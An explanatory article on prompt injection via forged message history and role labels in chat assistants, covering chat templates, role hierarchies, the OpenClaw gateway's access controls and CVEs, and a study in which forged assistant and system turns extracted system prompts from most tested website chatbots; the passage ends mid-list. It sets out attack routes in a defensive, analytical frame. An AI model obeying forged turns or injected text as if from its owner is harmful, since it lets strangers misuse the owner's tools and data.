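# Prompt injection through conversation history and message roles in chat-based AI systems

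## How text enters a conversation and who can put it there

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. It occurs when a model follows text from a less trusted source as if it came from a more trusted one. For example, a shop's chatbot might act on an instruction that a stranger left in a product review. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, count prompt injection among injection attacks, an older class of attack that arises wherever instructions and data travel through the same channel, so that data can be mistaken for a command.

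Chat assistants are open to a form of prompt injection that exploits message history and speaker labels. With every request, a chat-based system sends its model a list of past messages, each labeled with its speaker. Someone who can add to that list, or get text filed under the wrong label, can make their words look like the owner's request or something the model wrote earlier. How easy this is depends mostly on ordinary engineering decisions about where the list is stored and which program assigns the labels.

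### A model with no memory between calls

A person chatting with an assistant sees one continuous conversation, but the model doesn't retain earlier messages between turns. It predicts the next word of whatever text it receives, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a program that "essentially begins anew with each user prompt". Each time the person sends a message, the software around the model resends the earlier messages, called the message history, with the new one at the end.

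Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the interface through which developers call Claude, describes the interface as stateless, meaning the developer sends the full conversation history with every request. The developer's program adds each reply to the history as an assistant message, and Anthropic tells developers to keep that message unchanged. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. The first request in a conversation therefore holds one message, and the second holds three (question, answer, new question). After ten exchanges, the eleventh request holds twenty-one messages, only one of which the person has just typed.

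Nothing in such a request proves that the listed messages are a true record of the conversation. Anthropic's guide says that earlier turns don't have to come from Claude and that developers may use "synthetic assistant messages". OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, a page in its technical reference, says that messages with the assistant role are "presumed to have been generated by the model". Developers can use this freedom legitimately, for example to show the model a sample answer or carry over a conversation from another product. It also allows forged turns, which are messages in the history that their labelled speakers never wrote.

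Both companies now also offer to store the history themselves, so the developer sends only what is new. OpenAI has conversation objects with a lasting identifier, and Anthropic is testing message threads, which expire five minutes after the last request. The model still has to read the earlier messages, and OpenAI bills for all the earlier input in a chain of responses again at each step, even when the developer sends only a reference to the previous response. Storage with the provider doesn't guarantee that the history is genuine, because OpenAI lets a developer start a new conversation with up to twenty items, including assistant messages.

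Where the message history is stored between requests has a large effect on security. Kaya and colleagues examined 17 third-party plugins that add AI chatbots to websites. Three keep the conversation in a connection that stays open. The other 14 use ordinary web requests, which don't retain the conversation history, so they store it on the website's or plugin vendor's server, with the model provider, or in the visitor's browser. Eight plugins store it in the browser and don't check the history the browser sends back, so a visitor can forge turns.

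### One stream of text

Before the model reads the list, a chat template turns the labelled messages into a single text. The template is a fixed format that differs from model to model. Wei and colleagues divide a typical template into a tag that names the speaker, a separator between the tag and the message, and further separators between speakers and between turns. The reserved symbols used for these tags and separators are called special tokens. The finished text ends with the tag that opens an assistant message, and the model's continuation from there is the reply.

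Wei and colleagues describe two resulting weaknesses. First, the history comes from the server and the new message comes from the user, but the model receives them as one sequence with no strict separation. Second, the model learns the template's format in training but does not parse it strictly. Unlike a compiler, which rejects a file with a misplaced bracket, it interprets malformed input as best it can. It infers who said what partly from meaning, so it may mistake a passage that resembles a conversation inside a single user message for a real one.

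*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes newer systems the same way. The model receives system instructions, user questions, past dialogue, web pages and its own reasoning as one continuous stream, and the paper's experiments indicate that it identifies the speaker largely from the style of the text.

### Roles and the authority they should carry

The label on each message is its role. Most chat systems use four.

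- System: the developer's standing instructions for the application. They outrank everything else in the list.
- User: what a person types to the assistant. Ye and colleagues gloss this tag as marking text that is external, possibly adversarial, and in need of a response.
- Assistant: the model's own earlier replies, which it should trust and continue.
- Tool: results that come back when the model searches the web, opens an email or queries a database. The model should take this material into account and never obey it.

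Models that reason before they answer have a further label for that reasoning. Names and ranks also vary by company. OpenAI sets out its ranking in the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. It published a revised version in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI said in March 2026 that each instruction has an authority level, which the model uses when instructions from different sources conflict. Companies train models to respect such a ranking, a method called instruction hierarchy.

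The first Model Spec, from OpenAI (2024), states that the application always sets a message's role and the model never generates it. A role is therefore the application's claim about a piece of text, and it is only as reliable as what the application knows. The roles are also broad. In the same document, the user role is for what end users type, but it is also a "catch-all" for other data that the model is meant to have. One label can thus cover text from the assistant's owner, text from a stranger in the same chat and a document that somebody pasted in.

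On its recent models, Anthropic also accepts system messages partway through a conversation, subject to some rules about placement, and gives them the same top authority as the instructions at the start. This helps developers because some instructions become relevant only later. But it means that someone who controls the role field of a single entry in the history may be able to give text that authority without changing the application's configuration.

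The assistant role deserves at least as much care, though discussions of which roles take priority rarely mention it. A forged assistant turn can state that something is already settled, without giving any instruction. The model is likely to continue from there because it has no other memory to check the statement against.

### The software between the people and the model

The parts above are nearly enough for a chatbot on a web page, but an assistant that answers on several messaging apps and acts on someone's behalf needs more. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, is a good example because its documentation is unusually detailed.

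Messages reach such an assistant through channels such as WhatsApp, Slack, email or a web form. A program called the gateway receives them, stores the conversations, calls the model and runs the model's tools. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol* describes a "single control plane" to which the command line, the web interface and the phone apps all connect. The operator is a person authorised to run and configure the gateway, and the owner is the person the assistant acts for. A hobbyist is both, but in an office the operator and owner are often different people.

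The gateway divides its traffic into sessions, each a continuing conversation with its own message history. It stores a transcript of each session and rebuilds the history from it. In its notes on the chat window, OpenClaw distinguishes live on-screen events, which show delivery, from the durable transcript, which supplies the history. Anyone who can write to the transcript can therefore write part of every later request in that session, until the software trims, summarises or resets it.

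*Implementing Context-Aware AI Responses in Your Chat App*, a tutorial from Stream, which sells chat components, has the developer's program take the last five messages straight from the chat channel each time. A message drops out of the model's context once five newer ones have followed it.

The history people see can differ from what the gateway has stored. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol session control* explains that the gateway tidies the history it sends to screens. It strips certain tags, hides assistant entries that consist only of a code for "no reply" and replaces very large messages with placeholders, but leaves the stored transcript unchanged. These are sensible ways to keep the display readable, but they mean that anyone who says the owner can see a piece of text needs to specify whether it appears on screen or only in the stored transcript.

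Text can also arrive without anyone addressing the assistant. Anthropic's *Push events into a running session with channels* describes a feature of the company's coding tool that sends chat messages, monitoring alerts and test results into a session while the user is away. An alert may contain an error message, which may in turn contain whatever a visitor typed into a form.

Software can record provenance, or where each message came from. For example, when one session sends a message to another, OpenClaw stores it with an "inter_session" mark so that a reader of the transcript can tell it from outside user input. When an operator imports a conversation from another program, OpenClaw's gateway records the source and marks the content as untrusted reference material. Provenance is more specific than a role because it can name a sender or a session, while a role is one of only a few categories.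 But provenance is kept in the software's records, and the model reads it only if the software writes it into the text.

### Ana, Ben and four messages

Suppose that Ana has an assistant that can read her email, search her files and send documents. Ben, an outside contractor, is planning a workshop with her, and she has added the assistant to their group chat. A colleague of Ana's operates the gateway. On one afternoon the session takes in four pieces of text:

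- Ana's request in the group chat: find the venue's email and tell us what the room costs. Role: user.
- Ben's message in the same chat: could I have the floor plan too? Role: user.
- The venue's email, which the assistant fetches with its mail tool: the room costs 400 euros, deposit due on Friday. Role: tool.
- A note that the operator adds through the gateway: the venue is holding the room for us. Role: assistant.

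Only the first of these comes from the owner. Ana and Ben share a label because this kind of software commonly divides senders into the bot and everyone else. The code in Stream's tutorial, for example, gives a message the assistant role if the sender's identifier starts with "ai-bot" and the user role otherwise. The role alone therefore doesn't show which sender owns the assistant.

The venue's email is correctly labeled with the tool role. Its author is a stranger who needed only Ana's email address to send it, and the role is meant to mark the email as information, so that the model doesn't treat anything in it as a request from someone in the conversation.

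OpenClaw's chat.inject command adds an assistant note to the transcript and shows it in the web interface. The command does not start the model or send anything to the channel, so Ana and Ben, who are reading the group chat on their phones, never see the note. The model receives it on its next turn, labeled as its own earlier words.

A public copy of the source code shows that the programmers knew the label was not quite right. OpenClaw stores the note as a normal assistant message to keep its place in the chain of messages, with a comment that it is not model output. The code fills in "gateway-injected" in place of a model name so that other programs do not treat the note as something a model wrote. This record of provenance helps a person or program inspecting the transcript, but it does little for the model unless the name appears in the text the model reads. The code also has a place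 for a prefix before the note, which the model would read.

All four messages are harmless, but a harmful message could arrive by the same route as any of them. Ben could ask for files that Ana never meant to share, the email's author could write text meant for the assistant instead of Ana, and a note could record an agreement that nobody made.

### Injection, jailbreaking and who gets attacked

Prompt injection and jailbreaking often appear together, and some techniques work for both. Kaya and colleagues distinguish them by the number of parties involved. Jailbreaking involves two parties, a model provider and a user who wants to get around the provider's safeguards, for instance to obtain instructions for making a drug. Prompt injection involves three parties. The provider and the application developer are trusted, while an untrusted third party attacks the application and the people who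 rely on it.

Jailbreakers want output that the provider has forbidden, so a filter for dangerous content can check for it. But an injected instruction can look harmless, as in Kaya and colleagues' example of printing a number, and the harm depends on the application. Ana's assistant is meant to send documents, so inspecting the document or the wording of the request won't reveal that the wrong person asked.

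Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Ye and colleagues treat a chat jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged role, such as a system prompt or the assistant's own past replies, but note that jailbreaking as a whole is broader. Wei and colleagues inject fabricated histories and mostly measure whether the model then produces disallowed content, which is a jailbreaker's goal. Such cases are easier to classify by who is attacked than by technique. The same fabricated history is a jailbreak when someone uses it to get past the provider's rules, and an injection when someone uses it to make a company's chatbot act against the company.

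Prompt injection is direct when the attacker writes to the system themselves, and indirect when the system picks up the attacker's text from a page, an email, a file or other content. Ye and colleagues note that this distinction corresponds to the common one between injection through the user role and injection through the tool role. The correspondence holds for a chatbot with one user and a tool that works as intended.

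It holds less well elsewhere. Ben writes to the assistant directly and under the user role, but he is not the user the assistant serves, and Ana is the one with something to lose. Kaya and colleagues found that most of the website plugins in their study do not use a low-privilege role such as tool when they insert outside material, so an indirect injection can arrive with more authority than its origin warrants. It seems best to separate the path the text took, which "direct" and "indirect" describe, from the standing its role gave it on arrival.

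### Six positions an attacker can write from

The table sorts attackers by what they can access. In the first row, the owner is the business that runs the website, and in the other rows, the owner is someone in Ana's position.

| Position | Access needed | Role the text lands in | Does it persist? | Can the owner see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitor | A browser and a public chat page | User; any role, system included, if the site accepts an unchecked history from the browser | For that visitor's conversation | Only if the site or the plugin's vendor keeps logs |
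| Group member | A place in a chat that the assistant reads | User, commonly the same label as the owner's | Yes, while the message stays in the history | Yes, in the group chat |
| Author of content the assistant reads | The means to send an email, post a review or edit a page | Tool, if the software uses that role for outside content | In the history after the assistant reads it; longer in a knowledge base | At the source, if the owner looks there; seldom in the chat |
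| Another agent or session | A tool that can message other sessions | Usually user; OpenClaw adds a provenance mark | Yes, in the receiving transcript | In the transcript; not always in the channel |
| Person with gateway access | Operator credentials, or write access to the gateway's machine | User or assistant through normal commands; any role through the stored transcript | Yes | In the gateway's interface or files; not always in the channel |
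| Person holding the victim's login | A password, a signed-in device or an API key | User through a web page; any role with an API key | In the saved conversation through a web page; with a key, in the requests the thief sends | Through a web page, yes, if the owner reopens the conversation |

The routes in the first three rows require no break-in, and the third is open to by far the most people. Fifteen of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied can collect text from the website for the chatbot to use, and they do not separate the site's own text from its customers'. In a random sample of online shops, about 13 percent had already exposed their chatbots to such third-party content. Anyone who can post a review on those sites could write text that the chatbot reads.

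Ben has considerable power, though his position looks modest in the table. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says that everyone who can message an assistant with tools shares the authority of those tools. In that design, Ben may be able to use Ana's file search just by asking, without tricking the assistant. The documentation therefore supports one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust one another, and advises separate gateways for people who do not. Ana's group chat includes an outside contractor, so its members may not all trust one another.

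In the row for other agents, unlike the rest, the immediate writer is usually software. It may be passing on a task from its owner, or it may have read something hostile earlier. By default, any OpenClaw agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox (a restricted environment) can list, read, search and message every agent's sessions on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. Agents inside a sandbox can by default reach only the sessions in their own line of descent, which limits what they can do to others but leaves their own transcripts open to agents outside. The project says it does not regard this access as a vulnerability on its own, since everything on one gateway is supposed to sit inside one trust boundary. Whether the access is a problem in a given office depends on whether that is true there.

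OpenClaw treats anyone who can change the gateway's stored state or configuration as a trusted operator. Authenticated operators can read other people's histories, and they can alter conversations as well as add to them. An operator with administrative rights can rewind a session to the point before a chosen user message, edit that message and send it again. The gateway keeps the earlier version in an append-only store, so an investigator can find it later, but rewinding does not undo anything the tools have already done.

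The single row for logins combines cases that give a thief different abilities. Wei and colleagues distinguish people who reach a model through a web page from people who reach it through the programming interface. Web users can add a user message but can't edit the model's earlier replies. Callers of the interface supply the whole history, so they can make up any earlier turns they like. A thief with the password to Ana's chat account is in the first group, and one with her API key is in the second, though the made-up turns appear only in the thief's own requests and don't change Ana's saved conversations. If the stolen login opens the gateway itself, the thief becomes an operator. Better labels help very little in any of these cases, because a message the thief sends from Ana's account has the correct role and provenance even though Ana didn't write it.

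These cases, like those in any similar system, can be sorted by who can write to the conversation, which role their text arrives under, and what the text can set off. OpenClaw advises operators to work in a similar order, deciding first who may talk to the assistant, then where and with which tools it may act, and considering the model last, on the assumption that someone will manage to manipulate it. In Ana's group chat, Ben can write, and his messages arrive as user messages. What they can set off depends on what Ana has connected to the assistant. If it can only look up room prices, Ben has little to misuse, but if it can send any file she owns, he effectively has access to all her files.

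## Controlling who can reach the gateway

Text must pass the gateway before it can mislead the model. The gateway can reject a message before the model reads any of it, so this check doesn't depend on how well the model resists manipulation.

People can reach a gateway in two ways. Senders write to the assistant on WhatsApp, Slack or another channel, and the gateway accepts or ignores each message. Operators connect to the gateway directly, through a web control panel, a command line or another program that holds a password or token, and can read and change what it stores. In the workshop example, Ana's colleague is an operator and Ben is only a sender. This section again uses OpenClaw as its example, because its access settings and many of their failures are publicly documented.

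### What senders have to get past

OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes pairing, the usual check on direct messages. A stranger who writes to the assistant receives a code, and the gateway ignores that person's messages until an operator approves the request. Codes expire after an hour, and each channel holds at most three pending requests. An operator can instead set a fixed allowlist that strangers can't ask to join, turn direct messages off, or open them to everyone, which requires adding a wildcard to the allowlist.

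Pairing keeps strangers' direct messages from reaching the model. It doesn't limit what approved senders may ask for. Because it approves accounts rather than people, anyone who picks up an approved sender's phone can also message the model. Pairing also doesn't check what approved senders pass on, so if Ana forwards a stranger's email to her assistant, the model reads the stranger's text.

An operator who approves a second person could easily miss that both people will share one message history by default. OpenClaw puts direct messages from all channels into one main session so that an owner can start a conversation on one device and continue it on another. If the operator approves both Ana and Ben, the model reads Ben's messages when it answers Ana, and Ben can ask it about things she wrote. Another setting gives each sender a separate session. OpenClaw's security audit, a command that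 checks the configuration, recommends that setting when it detects several people sending direct messages.

The gateway checks group messages against two allowlists, one for the groups that the assistant accepts and one for the members who may trigger it. It can then apply mention gating, so that the assistant responds only when someone names it or replies to it. Replying to the assistant does not bypass the member allowlist. Mention gating does not check identity, since anyone who can post in the group can type the assistant's name.

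OpenClaw considers an open policy suitable for a private room of family or trusted colleagues, and recommends member lists or mention gating where strangers can join. Of those two, only a member list keeps strangers from triggering the assistant. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels use pairing by default, but a few workspace channels, such as ClickClack, trust every workspace member.

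Allowlists control who can trigger the assistant, but it may still read messages from other people. Suppose the operator allows only Ana to trigger the assistant in the group chat. Ben can no longer give it a task. But if Ana replies to Ben's message and asks the assistant to handle it, the gateway includes his quoted words by default and may add earlier messages from the thread. A stricter setting drops quoted and historical text from people who aren't on the list, and a middle setting keeps one message that the sender explicitly quoted. Under the strict setting, Ana would have to retype Ben's question about the floor plan before the assistant could help with it.

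Some chat messages are commands, which begin with a slash and are carried out by the gateway without using the model. OpenClaw accepts commands only from authorised senders, but if a channel's allowlist is empty or contains the wildcard, everyone on that channel may be able to use them. An operator who leaves the list blank to keep everyone out could instead let everyone in.

Two flaws in the plugin for BlueBubbles, which connects OpenClaw to iMessage, show how the lists can fail. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-22170* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, an empty allowlist made the pairing and allowlist restrictions ineffective in versions before 2026.2.22, so strangers could send direct messages. GitLab's *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (2026), from another such database, describes a flaw in version 2026.2.25 that let someone the operator had approved only for direct messages also pass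 the check for groups. OpenClaw also classifies the settings that match senders by name on Discord, Slack, Google Chat and Microsoft Teams as dangerous, presumably because people can change their display names.

### What operators can do

*Operator scopes* describes how OpenClaw divides operator access into permissions called scopes. The read scope covers logs and session histories. The write scope adds sending messages and calling tools. The admin scope includes all the others and is required to change the configuration. Narrower scopes exist for people who only need to see conversations or continue their own.

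An operator can use the chat.history operation to read what Ana and the assistant have said to each other, and chat.send to add a user message and start the model. That message has the same role as one from Ana's phone. The gateway also has a web interface that imitates OpenAI's. According to OpenClaw's *OpenAI Chat Completions (HTTP)*, the gateway treats a chat turn sent through this interface as the owner's if the sender has the shared password or token.

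The third operation, chat.inject, adds text under the assistant role, as in the operator's note about the venue. OpenClaw's *WebChat* lists other cases in which the gateway writes to the transcript as the assistant, including replies to commands and partial output from a run that somebody stopped. An ordinary OpenClaw transcript can therefore contain assistant messages that a model didn't write or didn't finish.

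Someone who steals operator access with the write scope can run many of the assistant's tools without writing a prompt injection. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol operator methods* describes an operation that calls a tool directly, subject to the gateway's tool policy. A few tools, including the one for scheduled jobs, also require admin rights.

The scopes give less protection when operators share a password or token, because OpenClaw treats anyone who presents it as a trusted operator. Several of its web interfaces restore the full default set of operator scopes even if the caller asked for fewer. Teams can instead give people named roles tied to verified identities. A role can limit which agents a person may use, hide other people's sessions, or require a sandbox for every session they start. When an administrator changes someone's role, the gateway immediately closes that person's connections.

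These roles still allow more than their names may suggest. A guest who can "view" other people's sessions can read the complete shared transcripts from every agent, including tool output. OpenClaw advises teams to do sensitive work in draft sessions and describes the scopes and roles as a guardrail among people who already trust one another.

### Why a session key authorises nobody

Each session has a key, which the gateway uses to find the right message history. OpenClaw describes this key as a routing selector, not an authorisation token. The caller's login and scopes determine whether they may access the history, so an operator with general read access can normally request Ana's history by its key as easily as their own.

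Designers of similar systems shouldn't rely on keeping session keys secret. Keys can turn up in logs, links and error reports, so the system has to check a caller's permissions even if the caller has a key. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-35657* (2026), OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.25 had a web address that returned a session's history without checking whether the caller had the read scope.

This use of session keys follows from OpenClaw's rule of one trust boundary per gateway. The rule exists because everyone who messages the assistant can use its tools with the same permissions. Separate sessions keep Ana's and Ben's conversations apart, but as OpenClaw points out, they don't give each person separate rights on the machine. According to its May 2026 documentation, the transcripts are ordinary files that any program with access to the disk can read. On a default installation, the agent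 can also run commands on the host without asking for approval.

OpenClaw accepts a shared company assistant if everyone who uses it is within the same trust boundary and it handles only company business. The assistant should run on a dedicated machine with its own accounts and have no access to anyone's personal email or password manager. Ana's assistant no longer meets the first condition once Ben joins the chat, so her work with him should go through a separate gateway that holds none of her private files.

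The product has since become easier to share. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, describes shared sessions in which several people work with one agent. The same release adds a sandbox for untrusted code, but it is off by default. The rule of one trust boundary suits a hobbyist running a personal assistant. In an office, following the rule requires someone to notice each time an outsider joins a chat, which is harder to keep up when the product makes joining easy.

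### Control panels on the open internet

On a regular installation, the OpenClaw gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on (loopback). But container images, which are ready-made packages for running the software on servers, accept connections from other machines by default. Operators can also expose a gateway themselves, for instance to reach it from a phone.

Many did so in the first weeks after the project became popular. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes how a security researcher found hundreds of control interfaces on the public internet. According to its account, dated 25 January, this led to credential access and execution. On 31 January, Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed instances, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration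 fuels takeover risk*, reported a count of more than 135,000 by the company SecurityScorecard on 12 February. A Censys search on 31 March found 63,070, according to CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

Censys found that most of the exposed panels in its January count still required a token before showing or accepting anything. When a panel is exposed, that token and the code that checks it are the main barrier between strangers and operator access.

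The fall between February and March is harder to interpret because the figures come from different companies' scans, though CyberDesserts considers the two methods comparable and attributes the fall to patches, firewalls and safer settings. The March search also covered only four network ports, so a gateway that moved to another port would drop out of the count but still be reachable. On the same day, the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 internet addresses probing OpenClaw's main port and classed 3,282 of them as malicious, though other software uses that port too. All of these counts predate OpenClaw 2.0, so they describe early 2026, not the current installed base.

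### Stolen tokens, stray transcripts and commands without permission

Keeping a gateway off the internet didn't protect it from the best-known OpenClaw flaw. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the control panel accepted a gateway address from a web link without checking it, connected immediately and sent the stored token to that address. If a victim opened a malicious link or page, an attacker could therefore get the token, connect to the victim's gateway, change its sandbox and tool settings, and run code on the machine. This worked even if the gateway listened only on loopback, because the victim's own browser made the outgoing connection. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reported no confirmed widespread exploitation, although researchers had shown that the token could be stolen in milliseconds.

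GitLab's *CVE-2026-28459* (2026) describes another flaw, in which a logged-in client could choose the transcript file and the gateway didn't check that it was in the sessions folder. The client could then create or extend transcript records elsewhere on the machine. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22352 · Npm · Openclaw* lists corrupted configuration and denial of service as possible effects, and says there is no proven way to run code using the flaw alone. The fix confines transcripts to the sessions folder.

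GitLab's related *CVE-2026-28482* (2026) reports that versions up to 2026.2.9 also built file paths from session identifiers without sanitizing them. A value meant only to select a conversation could make the gateway read or write other files. Attackers needed a gateway login to exploit this flaw as well.

A larger group of flaws came from commands typed into a chat. The write scope lets a client send text with chat.send, but that text may be a command reserved for administrators. The gateway therefore has to check permission to send the message and then permission to run the command. Several times it omitted or misapplied the second check. As in prompt injection, ordinary text could carry a command, but these flaws were in conventional code and didn't involve a model.

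OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026) describes one of these flaws, which let a client with only the write scope use a chat command to change the lists of people allowed to message the assistant. Such a client could permanently admit a new sender, a change OpenClaw reserves for administrators. OSV rates the flaw's severity 7.1 out of 10, or high. GitLab's *GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83* (2026) rates it 6.5, or medium, under an older version of the scoring system, and notes that the attacker must already have an authenticated connection.

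Session resets had the same problem. GitLab's *GHSA-5r8f-96gm-5j6g* (2026) explains that a direct request to reset a session required admin rights, but the equivalent chat command did not. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41371* adds that an attacker could archive the existing transcript and force the conversation into a new session. This flaw let an attacker remove history instead of adding to it, because the assistant would continue without the earlier messages.

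The July advisory concerns a failure of provenance, meaning that the gateway misidentified where a command came from. GitLab's *GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff* (2026) describes a session with an external channel attached, in which the gateway evaluated a command sent through chat.send as if it had come from that channel. The gateway then failed to apply the stricter scope checks for gateway clients. Miggo's *GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff* lists approvals, plugins, configuration and allowlists among the affected commands.

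Senders could also exceed their permissions. GitLab's *CVE-2026-35620* (2026) describes a command that turns the assistant's replies in a session on or off. The command should have been limited to the owner, but the gateway checked only whether the sender could run commands in general. A group member with that permission could have silenced the assistant, or turned its replies back on after the owner had turned them off.

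The table gives the publication dates and fixes. Each flaw affected versions before the one listed.

| Flaw | What the attacker needed | Published in 2026 | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway token theft (CVE-2026-25253) | A victim who opened a malicious link or page | 2 February | 2026.1.29 |
| Transcript written outside its folder (CVE-2026-28459) | A gateway login | 17 February | 2026.2.12 |
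| Change to sender allowlists (CVE-2026-35621) | Write scope | 30 March | 2026.3.24 |
| Change to the reply setting (CVE-2026-35620) | Permission to run chat commands | 30 March | 2026.3.24 |
| Session reset (CVE-2026-41371) | Write scope | 1 April | 2026.3.28 |
| History read without the read scope (CVE-2026-35657) | Access to the gateway's web interface | 10 April | 2026.3.25 |
| Admin commands through an attached channel (GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff) | Write scope | 2 July | 2026.5.18 |

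An outside audit later found related problems. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises the project's own announcement, reports that the security company Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. In some, permissions did not carry over correctly between steps of an agent's work, and in others the gateway checked one resource and then acted on another. OpenClaw fixed all the actionable issues in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. Another lesson was that a gateway should recheck permissions during long tasks, so that revoking someone's access also stops work already under way.

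### Whether injection alone is a vulnerability

All of these flaws broke a check the software was supposed to enforce. OpenClaw applies the same standard to reports of prompt injection, and usually closes a report without action if the attacker only got the model to follow injected text and did not also bypass a policy, a login or a sandbox. An earlier version of OpenClaw's security policy excluded all prompt injection attacks. It also excluded exposure to the public internet, as later versions still do.

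The project's main reason is that the gateway's design already assumes someone will manipulate the model, so a model following a stranger's instruction reveals no new defect in the gateway. OpenClaw says prompt guardrails reduce the risk of abuse but doesn't count them as a security boundary. It also says most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", and it leaves operators to prevent these through their settings.

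Some attacks that go through the model still meet this standard. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) records that OpenClaw rated a flaw involving configuration changes made by the model as high severity. The advisory calls the model "not a trusted principal", and the gateway should have refused the changes regardless of what the model had read. The report about the reply setting also met the standard. Its author pointed to documentation that reserved the command for the owner, and argued that this made the flaw more than ordinary steering of a shared agent.

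The case against the policy starts from OpenClaw's defaults. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* criticises a design in which a single agent both reads untrusted input and takes actions with high privileges. According to OpenClaw's own policy, the sandbox is off by default, so commands run on the host machine. Injected text could do serious damage there without bypassing a sandbox or approval step, because there may be none. OpenClaw could close a report that a stranger's email had made Ana's assistant send out a confidential file, if the assistant's settings allowed it to send files.

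Other organisations treat injection as part of the threat whether or not it breaks a documented boundary. MITRE lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the common techniques in its OpenClaw investigations. CyberDesserts says that repairing individual flaws won't fix the underlying trust model. It points to NemoClaw, an NVIDIA security layer that adds sandboxing, policy enforcement and network controls, as a sign of this.

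OpenClaw's standard is reasonable for deciding which reports require a change to the gateway's code, since no login check can make a model immune to misleading text. But it is a poor measure of whether an installation is safe, because it leaves out harm that the project's own defaults permit. Someone assessing Ana's assistant would learn little about injection from a clean advisory record. They would need to check whether her colleague had turned on the sandbox, required approval for risky actions and removed tools that the group chat doesn't need.

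## Protecting the message history from forgery

OpenClaw stores its transcripts on the gateway's machine, so nobody can rewrite an earlier message without operator access or a way into that machine. Many website chatbots lack this protection because they store the conversation in the visitor's browser, where the visitor can change it before sending it back.

### Three places to keep a conversation

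Suppose the venue for Ana's workshop has a booking chatbot on its website. A visitor asks what the room costs, and the chatbot answers 400 euros. When the visitor asks a second question, the model has to read the first exchange again, so the website needs a copy of it.

If the browser keeps that copy, it sends the server a list of three messages, each with a role. Visitors control what their browsers send, so this visitor could change the chatbot's answer to 40 euros or add a system message that the venue never wrote. The server receives a well-formed list and, unless it has its own copy or some other check, passes it to the model with the false role label, so the visitor doesn't have to disguise anything.

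If the application's server keeps the history, the browser sends only the new message and an identifier for the conversation. The server looks up the earlier messages and adds the new one under the user role. The visitor can still lie in that message ("you told me 40 euros"), but can't change the record of what the chatbot said. The server also has to check that the visitor is allowed to use that conversation, because identifiers, like OpenClaw's session keys, can leak.

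The third option is to store the history with the model provider. According to OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API*, this works with the Responses API but not with Chat Completions. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default and sets no such limit on items in a conversation object, so this option also affects how long the provider keeps customers' messages.

Storing the history with the provider keeps visitors from editing it only if the application's server calls the provider. Kaya and colleagues found one plugin, active on more than 130 sites, that called the provider directly from the visitor's browser, exposing the site owner's OpenAI key in plain text. Anyone who copied the key could send requests with any history at the owner's expense. Anthropic refuses browser requests from some organisations and tells them to use their own back end instead.

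### Eight plugins on about 8,000 websites

In a survey published in November 2025, Kaya and colleagues measured how often website chatbots leave the message history unprotected. Their search of the plugin marketplace for WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, returned 116 results. They dropped plugins that had fewer than 50 installations, didn't work as chatbots or couldn't run in their test setup, which left seven. They found ten more chatbots, mostly commercial products that work on any website, through search engines and comparison articles. They excluded enterprise products such as Zendesk and Intercom, so the results describe the chatbots of small businesses and organisations.

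Each plugin leaves recognisable traces in a page's code. The researchers looked for these traces in the August 2024 archive of Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, and found them on 10,417 websites, including some belonging to local governments, universities and international airports. The April 2025 archive contained 17,474 such sites.

Visitors could have attacked well below the full number of sites with traces of a chatbot plugin in their code, because many of those sites had no working chatbot. Of 200 randomly chosen sites that the researchers visited, 195 were online, 162 showed a chatbot and 125 had one that answered. An automated check of three popular plugins found working chatbots on 53 to 96 percent of their sites.

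The researchers tested all 17 plugins by installing them on their own site and inspecting the traffic. Eight accepted a message history from the browser without checking it, and these eight ran on about 8,000 of the 10,417 websites. Seven of them let a visitor forge both assistant and system messages, and the other allowed only forged assistant messages. Two plugins accounted for about 6,400 of the affected sites.

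Site owners had little chance of noticing forged messages. None of the eight plugins showed them in its dashboard, and the logs still showed the chatbot's original greeting after an attacker had removed or replaced it. With three of the plugins, an owner could have found the forged messages in the model provider's logs.

The researchers then tried forged messages on live chatbots at 300 sites that used the most popular plugin. They tried to get each chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, and included a contact address in every request so that site owners could opt out. A plain request worked on 1 percent of the sites, a forged assistant message on 55 percent, and a forged system message on 56 percent. At least one of the two forgeries worked on 73 percent. The leaks probably did little harm, since about three quarters of the prompts were minor variations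 on public templates.

### How much a false label adds

For controlled tests, Kaya and colleagues built a chatbot for a shop that sells water bottles. They ran it on 11 models:

- OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini
- Anthropic: Claude Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4
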